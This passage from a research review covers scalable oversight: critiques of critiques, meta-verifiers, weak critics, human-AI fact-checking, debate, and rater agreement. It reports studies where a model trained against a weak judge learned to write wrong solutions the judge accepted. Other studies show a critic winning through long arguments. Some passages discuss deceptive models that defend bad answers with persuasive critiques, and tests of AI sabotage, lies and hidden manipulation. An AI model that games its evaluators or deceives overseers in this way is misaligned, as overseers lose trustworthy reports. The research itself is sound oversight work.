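People answering alone got about a third of the questions right, far fewer than either model. They did far better when they could see the models' work, but much of that improvement requires no skill. A person who copied one of the two inputs at random would be right as often as the model was at the level below. People scored 7.0 points above this benchmark when reviewing the 7B model's answers, 5.5 points above it on the model's critiques, and 0.8 points below it on the second-order critiques. With the 72B model, the corresponding differences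 were +1.6, −1.6 and +3.9 points.

A stricter test compares people with the model at the same task. In English, people did better in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two, and were slightly behind on average. They seem to have added more in mathematics. When critiquing the 7B model's answers, people were right 53.1% of the time and the model 47.7%. In second-order critiques with the 72B model, people scored 70.3% and the model 64.1%.

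Accuracy then fell at the third order in three of the four settings. In mathematics with the 72B model it dropped from 70.3% to 65.6%, a difference of three questions. In English it dropped by two questions with the 7B model and rose by five with the 72B model. These changes could all be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that third-order critique is harmful, but it gives little reason to add a third level.

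Wen and colleagues also report that people usually took no longer on higher-order critiques, despite the extra reading, and felt more confident in them. In English with the 72B model, the average time fell from 22.4 minutes for answers to 15.5 minutes for second-order critiques. The task may have become easier, or people may have relied more on what they read. Confidence is a poor guide here, because with the 7B model in English, people were most confident at the third order, where they were less accurate than at the second.

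The researchers also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since its answers to them would all be alike. This makes sense for testing whether critics can settle disputes, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice when a model always gives the same wrong answer, a failure overseers should worry about.

### AI checking AI

In the third experiment, models did all the work, so Wen and colleagues could repeat the process ten times per question. Two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, rarely improved on their own answers by critiquing them, at any order of critique. The researchers then looked only at harder questions, those a model had answered correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. The last column gives the best of the three equal-effort votes.

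| Model and questions | Answer | First order | Second order | Third order | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, competition mathematics (MATH) | 22.8% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma, graduate science (GPQA) | 19.7% | 24.4% | 22.6% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Gemma, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 24.7% | 40.0% | 34.7% | 37.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen, MATH | 31.7% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
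| Qwen, GPQA | 22.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% | 24.3% | 23.5% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 25.7% | 39.6% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 38.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first critique. Qwen's third-order critiques beat every equal-effort vote on these three sets and two others, but only by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Gemma's beat every equal-effort vote on two of the five.

Even these small gains may partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. On questions a model usually gets wrong, its answers will tend to understate its ability, and almost any second attempt will look like progress. On GPQA, which offers four options per question, neither model reached 25% at any stage, so random guessing would have done slightly better. The choice of questions also puts voting at a disadvantage, because a majority vote amplifies errors when most of the answers are wrong. For Gemma on MATH, a vote among seven answers was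 right 19.9% of the time, less often than a single answer.

The next table shows why the models gained so little. It gives the accuracy of the critic's verdict at the first, second and third order, grouped by whether the two inputs to the critique were right or wrong.

| Inputs | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 42.3%, 46.5%, 51.1% | 55.5%, 55.7%, 52.3% |
| Both right | 64.3%, 89.8%, 92.8% | 98.4%, 97.1%, 98.9% |
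| Both wrong | 13.6%, 4.8%, 2.7% | 1.1%, 1.6%, 1.3% |

When the inputs conflicted, the models did little better than chance, and Gemma's first-order critiques did worse. By the formula above, even Qwen's 55.5% can add at most 2.75 points, a maximum it reaches only when half the inputs are correct. Wen and colleagues suggest that this weakness at telling true from false explains most of the difference between the two models.

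When both inputs were wrong, the models rarely found the right answer. Gemma did so in 13.6% of these cases at the first order but in only 2.7% at the third. The more verdicts it had read, the more it tended to agree with them. Adding levels of critique would therefore increase agreement between overseers without correcting the errors they share.

### Why higher levels might be easier

Wen and colleagues offer three explanations for the gains among people. Higher-order critique may shift attention from details to more general principles. Earlier critiques may give later critics a structure to build on. And people are often better at comparing two things than at judging one alone, as research on comparative judgement has found.

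The experiments don't separate these explanations, because each new level changed all three things at once. Each level also added another person's opinion, which can improve a verdict by itself. Researchers could test whether structure matters by giving some critics the same amount of material in the form of unconnected answers. They could also test whether critiques are easier to judge than answers by planting errors in both and seeing which ones people catch.

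The explanation based on comparison fits the task, because a critic with two conflicting answers can often ignore the other options and guess correctly half the time instead of a quarter. But the model experiments show that narrowing the choice to two answers is not enough, since neither Gemma nor Qwen reliably knew which was better.

The pottery example casts some doubt on the idea that higher levels are more abstract. Critics at both levels settled the question by comparing an option with the same line of the passage. With a long program, a second-order critic might likewise have to read the disputed code, and checking the critique would then require much of the knowledge needed to write it.

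The experiments also lacked several difficulties of real oversight. Each question had a single correct answer and no vague criteria, and the answers were short enough to read in full. Nobody had a reason to mislead, whereas a deceptive model could write a bad answer and a persuasive critique to protect it. The models were small and are now old, so both the poor results with AI critics and the good results with people checking AI might not hold for stronger models.

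### Checking a reported error and finding a missed one

A critique can fail by reporting a nonexistent error or missing a real one. A false report is often easy to check, because the critique identifies the supposedly wrong step. To check a critique that reports no errors, the next critic may have to search the whole answer again.

This difference affects how the AI company DeepSeek trains models to check mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a verifier for matching experts' scores. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the flaw it reported didn't exist. They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.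 The meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, and the verifier had been rewarded for earning high ratings from it, so the real improvement may be smaller.

Shao and colleagues state that checking reported problems is easier than finding them, and they use the meta-verifier only for checking. To label a new proof, they generate many independent analyses. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether the problem is real. If it confirms enough of the harshest analyses, the proof gets their score. If no analysis finds a real problem, the proof gets full marks. The procedure therefore guards against missed errors through repeated searching, not through critiques of critiques. It replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

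*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also uses a meta-verifier for proofs, but gives it an expert's assessment of each proof. This makes the second check much easier, since the meta-verifier can search the expert's list for errors that the verifier missed. The method is of little use for proofs that no expert can assess.

### Second-order critique compared with voting

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) compared second-order critique with voting as ways to check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B marked each step as correct or incorrect. In one condition, it then criticized its own marking and merged the critique with the original. In others, it marked every solution 16 times and took a majority vote, either on the overall verdict or on each step. The researchers trained smaller models on the resulting labels, some to give only verdicts and others to explain them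 as well. They then tested how well these models located the first error in a solution, using a score that combines accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions.

| Source of the training labels | Verdicts only | Verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One marking | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One marking, then a critique of it | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| 16 markings, vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| The same vote, then a critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
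| 16 markings, vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

A second-order critique and voting both improved on a single marking, but voting improved on it more. Voting had an advantage in this comparison, because 16 markings take far more computation than one marking, one critique and one merge. Adding a critique after a vote (fourth row) raised the score by 0.3 points for one kind of model and lowered it by 1.3 for the other. At this scale, a critique seems to replace some of the votes with less computation, but to add little after a vote.

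The benefit of a critique also did not grow steadily with difficulty. For models that gave only verdicts, the critique added 1.0 point on grade-school problems and 3.5 points on the hardest olympiad problems. For models that explained their verdicts, it added 2.8 points on the grade-school problems but lowered the score by 0.4 points on the hardest olympiad problems.

### Weak critics and strong models

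A critic might be useful even if it is much weaker than the model it criticizes. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, answered only 15.7% of a set of questions correctly, yet its verdicts on other models' answers matched those of the far stronger GPT-5.4 in 95.3% of cases. All eight models tested scored between 88% and 96% on this measure, regardless of how well they answered the questions themselves.

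The comparison shows that a model can judge answers it could not have produced, but it measures agreement with a stronger model, not accuracy. The agreement is also not corrected for chance, so if nearly all the answers were wrong, a critic that rejected everything would still score highly.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports the opposite habit in a model trained by imitation to criticize its own answers. The model recognized 98.8% of the correct answers but only 11.4% of the wrong ones. It called 4% of its answers wrong, when 27% were. With an added reward for accurate critiques, the model caught 57.3% of the errors when judging single steps, compared with 31.6% without that reward.

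In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ask the critic only to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case. The critic doesn't have to solve the problem or decide whether the answer is right. In their experiments, a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised its answer.

| Test | One attempt: alone | One attempt: with critique | 16 attempts: alone | 16 attempts: with critique |
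|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

In the mathematics test, the critic, Qwen3-1.7B, could solve only 40% of the problems in one attempt. However, the improvement there was two problems out of 60, and on the science test it was only 1.5 points. In the columns for 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, but an overseer who doesn't know which attempt is right can't benefit from that.

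The critic may have contributed little to the large gain on following instructions. Jin and colleagues compared the revised answers with first attempts, not with answers that the strong model had revised without a critique, so revision alone might have fixed many of the mistakes. In one test they deliberately reused bad critiques, choosing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where they could find them. With these, the model still scored 68.3% on a single attempt at following instructions, above the 61.6% it scored alone. But on the science questions, the bad critiques removed the benefit at 16 attempts.

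Helpful critiques, chosen because they had led to a correct revision elsewhere, outperformed bad ones in both tests when there were several attempts. Jin and colleagues conclude that good advice carries over from one answer to another. They may be right, but a critique that worked once on a multiple-choice question may simply have named the correct option.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also points out that a better final answer doesn't establish that the critique caused the improvement, and that an accurate critique is of no use if the model can't act on it. Several other methods still measure a critique by the revision that follows, because nobody then has to judge the critique itself. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critics when the revised answer is better than the original. In *Critique-RL*, Xi,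 Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics without supervision from a stronger model and report gains of 9.0% on familiar tasks and 5.7% on new ones for Qwen2.5-7B. These methods avoid an endless series of critiques by judging the answers instead, but someone or something still has to tell which answer is better.

Jin and colleagues also used weak critiques for training. The strong model first answers each question eight times, and the weak model criticizes each answer. The researchers keep a critique only if it is relevant and leads to a correct revision. The strong model then learns to predict, without seeing the critique, what it would have written after seeing it. After each round, the strong model produces new answers for the weak model to criticize.

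Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still there at the end of training. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the last round. That test had 121 questions, so the final gain of about one point could easily be noise.

The filter in this procedure needs the correct answers, so the supervision doesn't come from the weak critic alone. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has a similar limitation. A stronger model gained 12.3 points by learning from a weaker model's revisions, but the weaker model had written them using critiques that contained the correct answer. For work that nobody can check, developers wouldn't have the answers to run the filter, so they would need another way to tell helpful critiques from misleading ones.

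## Experiments on people who judge with AI help

A person who reads an AI's critique has to decide whether to believe it, usually without knowing the right answer. An early experiment suggested that people could do this well. OpenAI trained models to critique summaries and showed human evaluators eight critiques of each summary. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that these evaluators found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than a control group without critiques. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that a person had planted. Evaluators spotted 27% of these flaws without critiques and 45% with them, so even with help they missed more than half.

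The task was fairly easy, since a person could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes and check each critique against the text. OpenAI also found that models could often tell that an answer was flawed without describing the flaw, which limits how much their critiques can help a person. The gap between detecting and describing flaws showed no sign of shrinking in larger models.

### Why deference is the baseline to beat

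Another experiment from 2022, Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations. On exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's without checking.

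Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and the model is right with probability m whether or not the person knows. With this strategy, the two together are right with probability

k + (1 − k)m

If k is 20% and m is 75%, the team scores 80%. The model alone scores 75%, and the person alone scores 60% if they guess between two options on the questions they can't answer. The team does better than either one alone, even though the person never catches a mistake on a question they couldn't have answered unaided.

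The gain over the model alone is k(1 − m), which is 5 points in this example. It shrinks to 1 point if the model is right 95% of the time, and to zero on tasks where the person knows none of the answers. Researchers want scalable oversight for those tasks. A method that is only as accurate on them as always deferring to the model adds no oversight, no matter how much better people do with the AI than without it.

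### The confirmation bias experiment

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether people could do better than defer if they had time to investigate. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers and went through the same steps:

1. The participant estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
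2. The participant read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the estimate.
3. The participant researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

About half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who always accepted its answer would have done at least as well as either group on average, and saved about 16 hours of research.

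In the first wave of recruitment, the research questions seemed to lower accuracy, with 72% correct with them and 74% without. In the second wave, the figures were 75% with them and 74% without. A preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model was no more encouraging. The model alone scored 75%, people who chatted with it scored 69%, and people who also read short arguments for both answers scored 73%.

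Online research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The research questions did little to help them find contradictions. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 had written about its own wrong answers were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Some of the rise may have been reasonable, though. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes one wrong answer in five but never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the AI is right is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.20), or about 79%. A careful person should therefore become slightly more confident, even when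 the AI is wrong. But it would be a mistake to treat the unsuccessful search as strong evidence, because it had little chance of finding an error even if there was one.

The participants' research was somewhat informative, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong. The experiment also tested only simple kinds of help, with nonexperts and a 2023 model. But *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, found similar problems. Its 36 participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

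### Informing and persuading

AI help can raise agreement between a person and the AI in two ways. It can inform the person, who then recognizes more often when the AI is right. It can also persuade the person to accept the AI's verdict whether or not it is right. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to measure agreement separately for the AI's correct and incorrect verdicts.

Let c be the AI's accuracy, h₁ the person's accuracy when the AI is right, and h₀ the person's accuracy when the AI is wrong. If there are only two possible verdicts, then

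accuracy = c·h₁ + (1 − c)·h₀

agreement = c·h₁ + (1 − c)(1 − h₀)

Information and persuasion both raise h₁, but only persuasion lowers h₀. The table shows invented results for 100 cases, 60 of which the AI gets right.

| | No help | Help that informs | Help that persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person is right when the AI is right | 42 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Person is right when the AI is wrong | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
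| Person's accuracy | 70% | 76% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 54% | 60% | 71% |

Persuasion produces the largest rise in agreement, 17 points, and almost no rise in accuracy.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in a fact-checking experiment. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, reasoned about them and given a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output, and focused on 280 sentences where it was least confident. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of these, while people without help were right 69.3% of the time.

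People who saw only the AI fact-checker's search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Of the nine kinds of help, only this one significantly improved overall accuracy. Compared with people who had no help, this group did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts were right as much as 86% of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Seeing two reports that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed accuracy, possibly because people ignored them.

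Quoted evidence does not always help people judge accurately. The fact-checker had no incentive to mislead anyone, and a program ensured that its quotations appeared on the web pages, but a deceptive AI could choose real quotations that point to a false conclusion. In a later round, when the same pool of people had become better at fact-checking with practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full report with its verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy.

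A shared AI report can also make people agree more. In a very small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Nobody knows the paper's true quality, so the narrower range could mean that the critique informed the four people or anchored them to the same opinion.

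### Combining separate verdicts

Another way to avoid persuasion is to have the person and the AI judge separately and then choose between their verdicts. Jain and colleagues kept the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was more than 62% confident and otherwise used a majority vote among people. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, people voting without help 80.6%, and the combination 89.3%. The combination did better because people outperformed the fact-checker on the sentences where it was unsure.

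Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the quotations. Practice may account for part of this increase, since some of them had taken part in earlier rounds. With more experienced people in the later round, the combination reached 90.3% without the quotations.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that the method helped much less on a broader set of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people recruited online. The last column of the table gives the results of a rule that used the people's answer when they were confident and the AI was not.

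| Task | People (majority vote) | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that require searching | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden manipulation by an AI tutor | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
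| Sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Lies by an AI assistant | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All 952 test questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three on factual search and one on graduate science. That could easily be luck, and the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

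A larger gain was possible, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence did not identify these questions. On the three tests of deception, the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. But people and the AI made different mistakes. In the test with the AI tutor, people noticed social manipulation, such as steering a conversation toward a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links. Sending each type of threat to whichever is better at spotting it might work better than relying on confidence.

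### Help on the questions where AI is unsure

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from the questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. It didn't lower accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, probably because few people could answer them without help, but it could lower accuracy on easier questions.

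In the second kind of help, the AI split each question into subtasks, sent people the ones it was unsure about, and combined the answers. This is similar to iterated amplification, except that the AI does the splitting. In factual search, people handled nearly half the subtasks, and majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, a gain of only two questions out of 20. With long texts, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI had mostly replaced the people, who received only 0.5% of the subtasks. The AI alone also scored 62.5%.

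The method got every question wrong on the deception tests. The AI had divided the conversations by subject, for example into pieces of gardening advice, and had not included a subtask to check whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. If the split leaves out the question that matters, careful work on the subtasks can't answer it.

### Finding the actual error

Two overseers can both reject an answer and still disagree about what is wrong with it. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore scored verdicts and explanations separately. They collected long solutions from several fields. Experts had already confirmed the reasoning in each solution or marked its errors. Models and human experts then judged the solutions and described any errors they found.

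The table shows F1 scores for the verdicts. An F1 score is 1 when a judge accepts every correct item and no flawed ones. The last two columns show the share of flawed items in which the judge identified the error.

| Field | Verdict: best model | Verdict: experts | Error found: best model | Error found: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
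| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Such arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | – | – | 40% | 26% |

The best models matched or beat the experts in most of these comparisons, which suggests that AI could help even experts find errors. But the expert figures come from different numbers of people, with a single clinician for the medical exam and a majority vote of three for surgery. A model also decided whether each description matched the recorded error, so some experts may have lost points for describing it differently.

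The last row matters most for layered oversight because the conclusion is correct even though the argument contains errors. Models and experts both missed most of these errors. A level 2 overseer who compares only verdicts would count such a case as agreement and not notice that level 1 had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason.

Two other collections, on graduate science and mathematical theorems, have no human comparison. In the science collection, the best model found 69% of the errors. o3 found 79% when it could also see a correct solution, so models miss some errors that they could find with one. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

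### Debates before human judges

Debate is meant to protect a judge from persuasion by giving an opponent a reason to expose bad arguments. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. Carro and colleagues describe the mixed results of the early experiments. In 2022, short debates about a story did not help human judges. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In two 2024 studies with language models as debaters, debate helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from them, but without hidden information it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

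The first of the 2024 studies also found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a stronger consultant argued only one side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes this drop in accuracy to judges agreeing with stronger consultants more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in consultancies between people arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

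Consultancy is often a weak baseline, because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always defers to that consultant scores 50%, whereas a judge who always deferred to GPT-4 in the confirmation bias experiment would have scored 75%. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without beating deference to an AI that is usually right.

This also limits what we can learn from the human judges Carro and colleagues tested in 2026. Debate raised their accuracy by 16 points. In a group that saw a consultancy instead, with equal numbers of right and wrong consultants, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate clearly informed some of the judges, but the experiment doesn't show whether the judges would have done better by accepting an ordinary answer from the same model.

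The researchers improved the result by grouping human judges and weighting their votes by confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Confidence predicted accuracy better here than in the study of coding agents. The most confident 28% of judgements were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

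Discussion can even make AI judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 differing beliefs about a topic and required them to reach a consensus. Group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and judges in the majority only 5%. The consensus rule guaranteed full agreement among judges at the same level, but they reached it mostly because the minority conformed to the majority.

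*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human and AI judges agreed more often on claims about COVID-19 after debates than after consultancies that were not tailored to the judge. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and ordinary AI judges did about as well. AI judges that imitated particular people were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom the judges were imitating.

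### Debates before weaker AI judges

Experiments with weaker AI judges can separate the effect of criticism from the effect of extra argument. Elasky and colleagues found that a one-sided defense made judges more willing to accept a solution, whether it was right or wrong. In programming tasks, judges were less accurate with a second, independent defender than with a critic. In the pairings where debate helped, it did so because the critic gave judges a reason to doubt the solution.

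These judges saw models that had not been trained against them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models are trained against their judge. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the reward based on the verdicts of a weaker model, Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

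When the solver was trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions and earned a reward when the judge rejected them. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers based the reward on the correct answers.

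But training also rewards a critic for persuading the judge. In early runs, the critiques grew steadily longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The limit kept the judge reliable but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

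## Agreement measured on easy and hard tasks

Researchers who have people or models grade AI output often report how well the graders agree, to show that their results are reliable. These figures are the most direct evidence on whether agreement falls as tasks get harder. The best comparisons come from studies in which the same graders judge easier and harder material on the same scale. Figures from different studies are much harder to compare, because agreement also depends on the number of options, the treatment of ties and how common each verdict is.

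### Questions on which people split

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy behind each one, such as whether it follows the text of a law or the law's purpose. Each question had two opposing answers and a third option, "hard to say". On average, two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.47.

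| Question | Two annotators agree | Models and annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| The five questions with the most agreement | 76.4–81.2% | 75.3–78.9% |
| Does the opinion favor limited or active government? | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| Does it favor equal treatment or more equal outcomes? | 50.8% | 48.2% |

Models agreed most with people on the same five questions where people agreed most with each other. The two questions where people agreed least were among the three where models agreed least with people.

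Models can get this result even if they are no worse at the contested questions. If the annotators split two to one, a model that sides with the majority still matches only two-thirds of them. On each of these questions, the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, as we would expect from a fourth annotator of similar skill. The annotators probably disagreed because the criteria were vague. They can usually tell from an opinion whether its author relied on the text of a law, but the opinion may contain little about equality, and they then have to decide how much to read into it.

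The models also answered "hard to say" more often when the annotators disagreed, and most often when all three annotators gave different answers. A "hard to say" answer could therefore help identify cases that need more human attention. Disagreement among models may also help identify them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labeled 825 utterances that experts had also labeled, and the models' majority label was less accurate the more the models disagreed.

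### Gaps in the marking rules

The Thai bar examination offers clearer evidence about vague criteria. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essays, five on each of three questions. They all had the official marking rules and a reference answer.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and can take account of how far apart their scores are:

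α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The scale is the same as kappa's.

| Questions | Three examiners | Three leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Most of the disagreement came from three answers to question 2. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not cite the section of the law that decides the matter. Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns up to 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 points if it is good, but no rule covers this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these answers, the examiners' alpha was 0.73.

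More expertise would probably not have settled the dispute. The examiners had written the questions and reference answers themselves, and they agreed that the candidates' conclusions were correct but disagreed about how much the missing citation mattered. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked like the strict one, so anyone who saw only the models' scores would have thought the rules were clear.

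Question 2 was not especially hard to answer, either. The 42 human candidates averaged 4.5 points out of 10 on it, compared with 3.9 and 3.7 on the other two, although one of the lenient examiners had marked question 2. The eight models that also took the exam did worst on question 1, averaging 3.0. Yet the examiners' alpha was highest on that question, at 0.78, so a question can evidently be hard to answer but easy to mark, or the reverse.

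The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The examiners also had no practice round in which to compare their standards. One might have exposed the gap in the rules and let them fill it.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem in astronomy. Raters had to decide, among other things, whether later work had "substantially resolved" a research question. A nonexpert and a professional annotation team reached a kappa of 0.17. Two leading models reached 0.60 with each other, but none of the models tested exceeded 0.26 with the professional team. The study partly attributes the low agreement to its own instructions, which did not specify how skeptical a rater should be, and recommends fewer labels, with conditions that raters can check.

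### Agreement on the parts but not on the whole

Even when people agree about an answer's qualities, they may weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people compared chatbot answers on separate attributes and then overall. When the chatbots were asked for ideas on using up bananas, people agreed completely about the attributes, but agreement on which answer was better was only 40%. The majority choice among people matched the majority choice among models on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of 22 overall comparisons. Overall agreement was bound to be low because the researchers deliberately included many contested cases. The high agreement on attributes is more surprising.

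Experts also give different weight to the same qualities. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts rank AI-written reports on research questions, mostly in computer science. Two experts agreed on 55.0% of the paired comparisons, and a judge model agreed with the experts on 51.6%. One expert's rankings depended mainly on how relevant and complete a report was, while another's depended more on whether the cited sources supported the claims.

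Experts and the judge model agreed more often when the questions were more specific. When experts chose which claims to check against the cited sources, they agreed with the model 50% to 63% of the time. When they checked the same claims as the model, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time. Some of the earlier disagreement therefore arose because the experts and the model were checking different claims.

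Two studies of legal work also found that agreement varied by criterion or task. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law, a judge model agreed best with human reviewers on criteria with a clear structure and worst on presentation and form. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. In *LAiW* (2023), a study of Chinese law, three experts agreed less about judicial reasoning than about legal consultation for all five models tested. For GPT-4, the agreement scores were 0.57 for judicial reasoning and 0.77 for legal consultation.

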